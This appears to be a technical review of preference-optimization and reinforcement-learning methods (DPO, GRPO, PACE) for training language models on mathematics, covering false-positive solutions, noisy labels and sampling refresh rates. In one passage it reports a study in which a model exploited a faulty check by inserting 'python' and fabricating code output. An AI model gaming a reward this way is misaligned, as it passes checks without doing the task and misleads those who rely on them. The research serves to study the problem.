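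The judge also became better at finding faulty steps on ProcessBench, a test made for that purpose, and by the third round it outperformed a judge that another team had trained on 800,000 human step labels. Using it to choose the best of 64 solutions beat a majority vote by 0.3 to 1.7 points, and each retrained version chose slightly better than the one before. Tu and colleagues didn't run three rounds with a fixed judge, so we can't tell how much retraining the judge added to the model's own accuracy.

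### One round on three starting models

Before these longer runs, Tu and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs in a single round. The models wrote eight solutions to each MATH training problem. One version used the answer check to pick a right and a wrong solution at random. The others used an outcome reward model, which scores a whole solution at once, or a process reward model. The last version rejected solutions that the process reward model had scored highly despite their wrong answers, to keep the trained model from learning to exploit the reward model. The scores are averages over the same four test sets with greedy decoding.

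| Starting model | Start | Answer check | Outcome model | Process model | Process model with high-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.0% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The starting model mattered far more than the method of choosing pairs. Both Qwen models gained at least about five points with every version, and the differences between versions were within sampling error. Random pairs from a plain answer check did about as well as pairs from a trained judge, at least in one round.

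For Qwen2.5-7B, the answer check raised greedy accuracy on MATH500 by 10.0 points, from 64.2% to 74.2%, while pass@8 barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%. The model became much more reliable on problems it could already solve but learned to solve almost no new ones. Xiong and colleagues found the same for Gemma.

Llama 3.1 8B barely improved. Its best average gain was 1.1 points, which is within sampling error. Its MATH500 score was 21.6% before training and between 20.0% and 21.6% after. Tu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of DPO depends strongly on the base model's ability.

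A lack of pairs probably doesn't explain the failure. Llama solved 48.2% of the MATH500 problems at least once in eight attempts, so a large share of the training problems should have supplied both a right and a wrong solution. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain it either, because Pang and colleagues' procedure improved Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B on MATH from lower starting scores.

The missing NLL term is a plausible cause, since Llama 2 didn't improve on MATH without it either. Llama 3.1 had already gone through SFT, which it needed just to follow the answer format, but its low score suggests it still had a lot to gain from imitation. The Qwen models improved without the term, though. Tu and colleagues didn't test this explanation by adding the term to Llama 3.1's training.

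### Reinforcement learning on the same base model

Tu and colleagues compared their round-six model, which scored 48.2%, with models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by online reinforcement learning with an answer check. Those models scored 46.9% to 48.7% on the same five tests. With a standard error of 2.3 points, the scores are too close to rank the models. They suggest rough parity but don't rule out a real difference of several points in either direction.

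Published scores for the same method differ by more than the gaps between methods in the comparison. SimpleRL-Zero, one of the reinforcement learning models, averages 48.8% according to its developers and 46.9% in Tu and colleagues' latest table. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured 45.7%, and SunnyLin measured 45.6% for someone else's reproduction. SunnyLin's page lists 47.7% for another model, PURE-VR, but Liu, Wang and colleagues found 37.6%, with most of the loss on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Sampling error can't account for a drop that large on the bigger test sets, so it must come from the setup or the version of the model.

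The difference in compute is clearer. Each DPO round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training on four A800 GPUs.

| Method | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Six rounds of DPO | 4 A800 for just under a day | under 4 |
| PURE-VR | 8 A100 for 1 day | 8 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 32 H100 for 1.5 days | 48 |

All three used about 8,000 problems and no SFT. The H100 is a faster chip than the other two, so SimpleRL-Zero's extra computation is greater than the table shows. DPO could run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU in about three days. These figures are for complete runs, and nobody compared the methods' results after equal computation. Tu and colleagues concede that DPO lacks exploration and may not keep improving in long training, where reinforcement learning could do better.

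#### Online-DPO-R1

Zhang and colleagues ran both preference optimization and reinforcement learning themselves, starting from the same base model. Their project, Online-DPO-R1, pairs the best solution to a problem with the worst in every round. The problems came from MATH and the much larger NuminaMath collection. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* page reports final averages on the same five tests but no scores by round.

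| Training | MATH and NuminaMath | MATH only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Imitation of its own right solutions (RAFT) | 44.4% | – |
| DPO | 47.0% | 44.1% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 46.2% | – |
| PPO | 51.8% | 50.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.8% | – |

PPO beat DPO by 4.8 points on the full set of problems, but five AIME24 problems account for 3.3 of those points. The comparison on MATH problems alone is stronger evidence, because PPO led by 6.4 points and scored higher on all five tests. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also ranked iterative DPO behind PPO in a later comparison, which left out AIME24 as too noisy.

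These results seem to weaken Tu and colleagues' claim of parity, although the two DPO procedures differ. Zhang and colleagues' DPO run on MATH problems finished at 44.1%, close to Tu and colleagues' 44.5% after three rounds. Tu and colleagues then gained 3.7 more points as they raised the temperature, and they suggest that the extra variety this produced is why their final model outscored Online-DPO-R1's 47.0%. Their model led by only 1.2 points in that evaluation and by 1.9 in the second (46.9% to 45.0%), and both leads are too small to test the explanation.

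The NLL term lowered the average by 0.8 points, too little to be a detectable difference. SFT before DPO had a larger effect. SFT alone brought the model to 44.4%, and DPO added another 7.4 points. The drop Tu and colleagues found after SFT on Qwen2.5-7B therefore doesn't generalize to every SFT dataset, and they attribute it to the quality of the solutions they used.

The total gains are less certain than the final scores, because the base model's score varies with the evaluation. RLHFlow reports a MATH500 score of 65.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the project page but 52.4% on the page for the released model.

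## Wrong solutions that pass the answer check

Tu and colleagues raised the temperature to get usable pairs from more problems. Sampling more solutions per problem has the same effect, and it helped Gemma up to about 12 solutions. But a correct answer found only after many attempts is more likely to be a false positive, with faulty reasoning behind it. DPO then makes that reasoning more probable, and the next round samples its solutions from the resulting model.

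### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Suppose a model correctly calculates that Natalia sold 24 clips in May, then mistakenly multiplies by 3, as if the problem covered three equal months. The result is 72, which is the correct total, so the solution passes the answer check.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, identified six kinds of false positive in the solutions of a small Qwen3 model that had learned from final answers alone. Some are numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Others contain an error that doesn't change the final answer, as when a model finds $x=-5$ instead of 5 but only has to give $|x|$. In "miracle steps", the model goes from confused working to the right answer without deriving it. Mang and colleagues suspect that it often remembers the answer. When they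 made the model answer without reasoning, its 64 most probable answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other false positives.

Answer checks rarely accept a wrong final answer in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checks accept are correct. These checks more often make the opposite mistake, rejecting 7% to 14% of correct answers, mostly because of notation or formatting. In DPO, that mistake can make a correct solution the rejected response in a preference pair.

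### Why hard problems produce more of them

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model solves a problem with sound reasoning, and $\epsilon$ the probability that an unsound solution passes the check. If every sound solution passes, the share of false positives among the passing solutions is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

The table applies this to two problems, with $\epsilon$ at 2%.

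| | Model solves it half the time | Model solves it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions in 10,000 attempts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Unsound solutions that pass | 100 | 198 |
| False positives among passing solutions | 2% | 66% |
| Chance of a usable pair from 2 samples | 50% | 6% |
| Chance of a usable pair from 16 samples | almost 100% | 38% |

Sampling more solutions per problem changes which problems enter the training set, but it doesn't make a passing solution to a given problem any less reliable. With 1,000 problems of each kind, two samples per problem give about 560 pairs, and the chosen solution is a false positive in 9% of them. Sixteen samples give about 1,380 pairs, and the share rises to 20%.

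Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They assume that nothing is known about a problem's difficulty beforehand, so every value of $\alpha$ is equally likely, and that exactly one of $N$ solutions passes. The expected probability that this solution is a false positive is then $N\epsilon/(1+N\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon$ at 2%, that is 4% for one pass in two attempts and 24% for one pass in 16.

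Hard problems also require larger changes to the model, even with a perfect check. Rao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the divergence from the reference model needed to reach a given success rate. Reaching 90% on a problem requires a divergence of at least 0.37 if the starting rate is 1 in 2, and at least 2.18 if it is 1 in 16.

### What human and model graders found

To test the prediction, Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per problem. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates then graded 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group each solution came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group.

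| Share of passing solutions graded as wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, and both model graders found a similar trend. The percentages themselves are less certain, because only one person graded each solution and a strict grader could have raised them. The groups also leave out problems on which both of the first two solutions passed, where false positives should be rarest.

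The human graders found two to four times as many false positives as the models did. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models, including GPT-4o, were poor at detecting them. Using another model to filter solutions may therefore leave many false positives in the training data.

If Qwen3-8B's unsound solutions had a 2% chance of passing, the formula would predict 4% false positives in the first group, but the human graders found 28%. To match their figure, that chance, $\epsilon$, would have to be about 19%. Either unsound solutions pass far more often than in the worked example, or the graders rejected some solutions for gaps that others would excuse.

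An older study, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), found lower rates overall but a similar pattern. Manual inspection showed that 8% of a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers on MATH were false positives, and the rate rose to 30% at the hardest level. The rate was also about 30% for problems where the majority vote was wrong and only one of 256 samples had the right answer. Removing false positives lowered the estimated pass@256 from 84.5% to a little over 68%.

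### Repairing failed solutions

Rao and colleagues propose PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration), which samples only twice per problem and tries to repair failures. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes two solutions at a temperature of 1.0, and the answer check marks them.
2. If one is right and the other wrong, they become an ordinary preference pair. If both are right, the problem drops out.
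3. If both are wrong, the model receives the problem, one failed solution and the reference answer. It then writes a new solution that should lead to that answer.
4. A consistency filter tests the repair. It removes the final answer, leaves the reasoning, and has the model complete the solution with greedy decoding. The repair survives only if the model reaches the reference answer again.
5. The repaired solution becomes the chosen response. The rejected one is whichever failed attempt the model considers more probable.

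DPO then trains the model on all the pairs, without an NLL term, and the result becomes the next round's sampling and reference model.

The repair step resembles STaR's hints, but PACE also provides the failed attempt, which seems to matter. When Rao and colleagues left out the failed attempt, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy after training was 18.0%, about the same as before training, compared with 22.2% for full PACE. Without the consistency filter, accuracy was 21.0%, lower than the 21.7% from two samples with no repair, so unfiltered repairs may be worse than no repairs.

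PACE can create false positives of its own, because its filter checks that the reasoning leads the model to the reference answer, and faulty reasoning can do that too. In one problem, $z$ is purely imaginary, $(2+i)z = 1 + ai^3$, and the task is to find $|a+z|$. A repaired solution that Rao and colleagues print sets $z = bi$ and obtains $b=-1$, but then has $2b=a$ instead of $2b=-a$. The wrong equation implies $a=-2$, yet the solution gives the correct value, $a=2$, and the correct final answer, $\sqrt{5}$.

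Imitating the repaired solutions alone lowered accuracy from the starting model's 17.9% to 11.0%. Rao and colleagues conclude that the model needs to contrast right and wrong solutions. But Llama 2 improved on all three of its test sets when it imitated correct solutions it had written itself, so the repaired solutions may also be poor examples to copy.

### Four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B

Rao and colleagues ran four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 40,000 problems per round. They compared PACE with Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO, which doesn't repair solutions. The scores are averages over five test sets: MATH500, Minerva Math, College Math, OlympiadBench and AMC23. The figures after "±" are standard deviations over three random seeds.

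| Method | Average number of pairs | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 4 | Divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples | 5,246 | – | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 0.0031 |
| 4 samples | 9,692 | – | 21.1 ± 0.8 | 0.0045 |
| 8 samples | 13,224 | – | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 0.0058 |
| 16 samples | 16,241 | 21.5 | 20.7 ± 0.3 | 0.0071 |
| PACE | 6,197 | 19.8 | 22.2 ± 0.5 | 0.0029 |

With 16 samples, accuracy fell from 21.5% in the first round to 20.7% in the fourth. Rao and colleagues attribute the decline to false positives (wrong solutions that pass the answer check), which they think become more common as training goes on. With PACE, accuracy rose in every round, from 19.8% to 22.2%, and each problem took a fifth of the time to process.

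The changes are small for these test sets. The choice of test problems gives the average a standard error of about 1.4 points, mostly because AMC23 has only 40 problems. By Wang's rule of thumb, a difference must be close to 3 points to be detectable. The 0.8-point decline is well below that. PACE's 2.4-point rise also falls short, although its steadiness makes some improvement likely.

PACE's half-point lead over plain two-sample training comes entirely from AMC23, where it scored 20.6% against 18.0%. On the other four sets combined, the two methods scored about the same. So with correct labels, repairing solutions added no clear benefit to sampling only twice.

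The evidence that 16 samples did worse than two for Llama is stronger, because the 1.0-point gap is about three times its standard error across seeds. The gap may not hold on other test problems.

#### False positives or more training

The 16-sample runs also trained on three times as many pairs as the two-sample runs. Each round made two passes through the data, so the model received about three times as many updates and moved further from the reference model. Too much training could therefore explain the lower score, even if false positives did no harm.

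To separate the two explanations, Rao and colleagues trained every version on 5,000 pairs. Accuracy was 21.3% with two or four samples and 21.4% with eight or 16, which doesn't support their statement that 16 samples did worse than four. Any serious damage from the extra false positives should have appeared here, because the pairs from 16 samples would still include more of the hard problems. This suggests that the amount of training is the likelier cause. PACE reached 21.9%, half a point above the versions with eight and 16 samples.

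Larger samples did not clearly harm Qwen3 models either. The table shows average accuracy on the same five tests. The two larger models were trained for four rounds and the smallest for one.

| Starting model | Start | 2 samples | 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 56.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | – | 33.7% | 36.3% | 34.1% |

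For the two larger models, all versions finished within about a point of each other. Rao and colleagues suggest that extensive reinforcement learning had already left these models little room to improve. The smallest model gained steadily from more samples and finished 2.2 points above PACE. When it wrote long reasoning before its solutions, its accuracy rose from 37.6% with two samples to a peak of 40.6% with eight, the same as PACE, then fell to 39.9% with 16.

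*Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, deliberately favours hard problems. Its method concentrates on topics where the model makes many mistakes and drops the easiest 30% of the problems that the model solves only some of the time. Over eight rounds, this took Llama 3.1 8B to an average of 28.7% on eight tests, compared with 26.9% for ordinary iterative DPO. The harder problems should have supplied more false positives, but any harm they did was smaller than the overall benefit of the selection.

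#### The low starting score

Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.0% on MATH500 in these experiments. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* reports the same figure, which suggests that the two papers share an evaluation setup. But *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports 52.2% for the same model and test. Differences in the prompt, the length limit or the way a program extracts the final answer could explain the gap.

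After four rounds of PACE, Llama reached 36.6%, still almost 16 points below the other paper's score for the untrained model. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in a form that the evaluation accepts. Comparisons within one paper are fair if the paper evaluates every method the same way, but comparisons across papers could be very inaccurate.

### When a fifth of the labels are wrong

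Rao and colleagues also replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and repeated the four rounds on Llama. A solution to an altered problem passes only if its final answer is 0. The last column gives the share of altered problems for which the model produced such a solution.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Altered problems matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
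| 16 samples | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |
| PACE | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% | 4.9% |

Repeated sampling alone would produce the increase from 4.3% to 28.1%. If each solution has a 2% chance of ending in 0, at least one of two solutions will end in 0 4% of the time, and at least one of 16 will 28% of the time. With 8,000 of the 40,000 problems altered, about 9% of the training pairs have false labels with two samples, 15% with 16 samples and 7% with PACE.

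The filter seems to have worked well here. PACE asked the model to justify an answer of 0 on most of the altered problems, but few of these justifications passed the filter, and PACE matched barely more false labels than two samples alone did. A more plausible wrong answer might have been easier to justify and harder to filter out.

The accuracy scores don't follow the number of false labels. The two-sample run had a smaller share of bad pairs than the 16-sample run, but its accuracy fell to 12.7%, far below that of the untrained model. Rao and colleagues attribute the fall to a shortage of training pairs, but corruption reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, from 4,221 to 3,722, and two samples had given good results with correct labels. Rao and colleagues report no error bars for this experiment, so an unstable run could also explain the fall. PACE finished 1.3 points above the 16-sample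 version after trailing it in each of the two previous rounds.

#### Other kinds of wrong label

Replacing answers with "0" is artificial, because real errors vary from problem to problem and a model may make the same mistakes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong labels that the model never produces from those that it does. Labels it never produces only waste samples, because no solution passes, but training reinforces the wrong answers it does produce. Most of the "0" labels acted like the first kind, since none of 16 samples matched the label for 72% of them.

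Other researchers have tested more realistic labels, mainly with online reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) replaced correct labels with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written itself. Accuracy after GRPO was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8% lower when all of them were. They also found that 16% of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier dataset were correct, which had made training look more tolerant of errors than it was.

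*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most common wrong answer to a problem as a false label. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, accuracy in most settings stayed close to that of training on correct labels. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the problems had their rewards reversed. Reversal is a harsher test because it rewards every wrong solution to a problem and penalizes every right one, while a false label rewards only one wrong answer.

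The pattern of a check's errors can matter more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums with deliberately faulty checks. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A check that accepted near misses made accuracy level off too early, because almost every solution soon passed and the model had little left to learn from. When the check accepted any solution containing the word "python", the model began writing code with made-up output, and accuracy collapsed. False positives are therefore most dangerous when they reward behavior the model can repeat across problems.

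Naturally occurring false positives don't always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained programming models with tests that accepted some wrong programs. The share of rewarded false positives stayed flat during training, and the models still improved. In mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that rewarding correct final answers also increased how often the reasoning was sound. But a language model judged the reasoning, and the human grading of Qwen3-8B's solutions suggests that such judges miss many faults.

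## Refreshing the sampling model every few updates

In the preference runs described so far, the model learned from solutions that an older version of itself had written, often hundreds or thousands of updates earlier. By the end of a round, it may have stopped making the mistakes in its training pairs and started making others. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of this delay by varying $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the sampling model. They tested both mathematics and chat, and compared DPO with GRPO, starting both from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

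### Where the usual rounds fall

The usual round falls between offline training ($s=\infty$) and fully online training ($s=1$). It refreshes the sampling model once per pass over the data, so its $s$ depends on how much data the pass contains.

| Training run | Updates between refreshes | Pairs between refreshes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 on GSM8K | up to 5,000 | 55,000–60,000 |
| Gemma with Python | about 470–625 | 15,000–20,000 |
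| Llama 3.1, $s=100$ | 100 | up to 6,400 |
| Llama 3.1, $s=10$ | 10 | up to 640 |
| Llama 3.1, online | 1 | up to 64 |

For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues trained on about 257,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection, after removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems. At 64 problems per update, one pass through the data takes about 4,000 updates. Of the runs that refreshed the sampling model, even the slowest did so about 40 times per pass.

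### GRPO's objective

GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem and minimizes

$$-\sum_i \sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_i\big), \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, and $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a fraction $c$ in the rewarded direction. The loss also includes a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

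With $s=1$, the same model writes the solutions and learns from them, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only with $s=1$. The usual proof that the ratio corrects for outdated solutions assumes a separate score for each token, but GRPO gives the whole solution one score. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) later offered a justification for training on older solutions, provided the method limits the size of its updates or adjusts the mix of data.

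If $k$ of $G$ solutions are right, the online update works out as

$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big),$$

where each $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right or the wrong solutions. GRPO therefore raises right solutions relative to wrong ones, as DPO does. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, use this shared contrast to argue that GRPO is a form of DPO.

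The factor $k(G-k)$ is zero when all the solutions are right or all are wrong, so GRPO learns nothing from the same problems that give DPO no pair. Lanchantin and colleagues report that roughly half of the NuminaMath problems in a batch dropped out for this reason. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) likewise found that less than half of a typical GRPO batch was useful. Its method, which fills the whole batch with useful samples, matched GRPO's final accuracy with 40% to 70% as many updates.

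Skipping a problem that the model never solves can work better than penalizing every attempt at it. In Xiong and colleagues' *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Reinforce, a simpler method than GRPO, averaged 53.9% on three mathematics tests when it lowered the probability of every wrong solution. It averaged 56.4% when it skipped problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about the same as GRPO's 56.3%.

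GRPO and DPO weight the remaining problems differently. In the formula above, a problem with 29 right solutions out of 30 gets 13% of the weight of one with 15. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This division raises the 13% to 36%. DPO with one random pair per problem initially gives both problems the same weight.

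### Mathematics results

Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each test problem at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged the accuracy. The figures in brackets are the standard errors they report.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) | 23.7% (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) | 28.8% (7.0) |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) | 35.1% (5.3) |
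| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) | 31.4% (4.3) |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) | 32.9% (5.2) |
| GRPO, $s=1$ | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) | 33.6% (5.1) |

The bracketed figures look too large to be standard errors of these averages. For an average over 50 passes through MATH500 to have a standard error of 1.2 points, single passes would need a standard deviation of about 8 points, but the maximum possible with 500 problems is about 2.2. The figures are more likely standard deviations between single passes, which would leave only about 0.2 points of sampling noise in the MATH500 averages. They don't account for the choice of test problems or variation between training runs, and Lanchantin and colleagues don't describe repeating any run.

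Every refreshed run beat offline DPO on all three tests, by 3.5 to 5.2 points on MATH500 and 2.4 to 3.2 on the 1,980-problem NuminaMath test set. Offline training achieved only about half of the total gain. All of these comparisons use the same offline run, so they would exaggerate the benefit of refreshing if that run scored low by chance, but four separate runs showed a benefit.

Refreshing more often than every 100 updates made no clear difference. The three refreshed DPO runs finished within 0.3 points of each other on NuminaMath, and the $s=100$ run scored highest on MATH500. The experiment had no setting between 100 and infinity, where the usual rounds fall, so it can't show how much accuracy Llama 2 lost by waiting up to 5,000 updates for new solutions.

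The offline run also kept its original reference model, while the refreshed DPO runs replaced the reference together with the sampling model. In the Gemma experiments, keeping the reference fixed lowered the MATH score by 3.2 points even with new solutions each round, so the fixed reference may explain part of the offline run's deficit. GRPO did well with a fixed reference, but its penalty for diverging from that reference had a weight of only 0.001 and barely constrained the model.

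#### Why DPO and GRPO score alike

Online DPO scored 0.6 points above GRPO on MATH500, 0.8 above on NuminaMath and 0.7 below on AMC23. Changing GRPO's group size had a larger effect. GRPO scored 55.7% on MATH500 with 4 solutions per problem, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12. Neither loss was clearly more accurate, though a real difference of a point or two could have gone undetected.

The two methods were also closer than their formulas suggest. In the online mathematics run, the reference model changed after every update, so it matched the model being trained whenever a new update began. Both log-ratios in the DPO loss were then zero, and the update was

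$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla \log p(y_w) - \nabla \log p(y_l)\big).$$

Apart from the constant and the small penalty, this is GRPO's update for one right and one wrong solution. The methods otherwise differ mainly in how many solutions they use.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried training DPO on every pairing of a right solution with a wrong one, and also tried adding the GRPO loss to that version. Neither change substantially affected reward on held-out problems.

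Wu and colleagues reduced GRPO to two solutions, or one pair, per problem. This version kept 98.1% of the average accuracy of GRPO with 16 solutions, with an eighth as many sampled solutions and 21% of the training time. Using 16 solutions still gave higher average accuracy in 19 of 25 comparisons, mostly by less than 2 points.

Refreshing less often can also save time. With $s=100$, separate machines can generate the solutions for the next 100 updates in parallel, without waiting for each update to finish.

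### Chat results

For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They scored the responses with the reward model Athene-RM-8B and used the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt for DPO training. Two OpenAI models then judged the results on AlpacaEval, which compares responses with a baseline model's and adjusts for length, and on Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts.

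| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Lanchantin and colleagues' chat table appears to have two column headings swapped. The order here matches the labels in their table of joint training results.

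Refreshing the sampling model helped again on AlpacaEval, where online DPO gained 55.8 points with GPT-4-1106 as judge and offline DPO gained 25.9. Online DPO also led GRPO by 7.9 points on that measure, well beyond the reported standard errors of 1.0 and 1.2. But GRPO led by 3.9 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, so the ranking depends on the evaluation. The reference model stayed fixed in these runs, which makes the DPO and GRPO losses less alike than they were in mathematics.

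Training with $s=100$ worked for mathematics but was too unstable for chat. The reward model is only one of several possible reasons.

| | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | about 257,000 | 1,000 |
| Updates in one pass | about 4,000 | 32 |
| Marking in training | answer check | reward model |
| Final evaluation | answer check | GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o |
| $\beta$ in DPO | 0.1 | 0.01 |
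| Reference model in refreshed DPO runs | replaced at each refresh | fixed |
| Adam's epsilon | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Gradient clipping limit | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompts per update | 64 | 32 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 2,048 | 1,024 |

At $s=100$, the mathematics runs covered about a fortieth of the training problems between refreshes, but the chat runs covered every prompt three times with responses from the same outdated model. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ that restrains the model less and an epsilon that Lanchantin and colleagues associate with sudden collapses. They attribute the instability to their chat hyperparameters and don't report trying $s=100$ with the mathematics settings. They also don't report results for $s=32$, which would have refreshed the sampling model once per pass through the chat prompts.

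### Response length and entropy

Replacing the reference model also helped keep training on mathematics stable. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed, online DPO's responses became extremely short and its reward on held-out problems fell. Early in training, the model's short solutions were more often right than its long ones, so the chosen solutions tended to be shorter. In an unstable run, this tendency could grow until the model barely reasoned. In stable runs, responses gradually grew longer.

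In chat, responses grew longer for a different reason, which was that the reward model scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues did not change the training reward, but they chose the final model by its length-adjusted reward. AlpacaEval also adjusts for length, so longer answers are less likely to explain the gains.

The entropy of the model's output fell in all the mathematics runs that refreshed the sampling model, with both DPO and GRPO. Offline training showed no fall, but the measurement there covered only solutions from the unchanged sampling model, so it couldn't detect one. Adding an entropy reward to the loss didn't reliably keep entropy stable. Entropy fell less in chat, perhaps because continuous scores leave more room for improvement than right-or-wrong marks.

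### Training on both rewards

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether training on one task helps the other, using online DPO throughout. The AlpacaEval scores below come from GPT-4o.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8 |
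| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6 |

Chat training with the reward model alone lowered MATH500 accuracy by 12.4 points and wiped out the gains from earlier mathematics training. Mixing both tasks in each batch, which kept the answer check in use, preserved nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that mathematics training also improves chat scores because the chat tests include mathematics and programming questions. The amount of data is another possible cause, since the chat-only run used 1,000 prompts, the mixed run 50,000, and the run that ended with chat 100,000.

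### Where GRPO pulls ahead

Other comparisons found larger gaps between DPO and GRPO, but they refreshed the sampling model less often for DPO than for GRPO, or not at all. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on NuminaMath problems and averaged results over 16 solutions per test problem.

| Training | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
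|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 76.0% | 31.2% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| RAFT | 77.4% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 52.3% |
| RAFT with clipping | 80.2% | 44.9% | 43.3% | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 81.3% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 56.3% |

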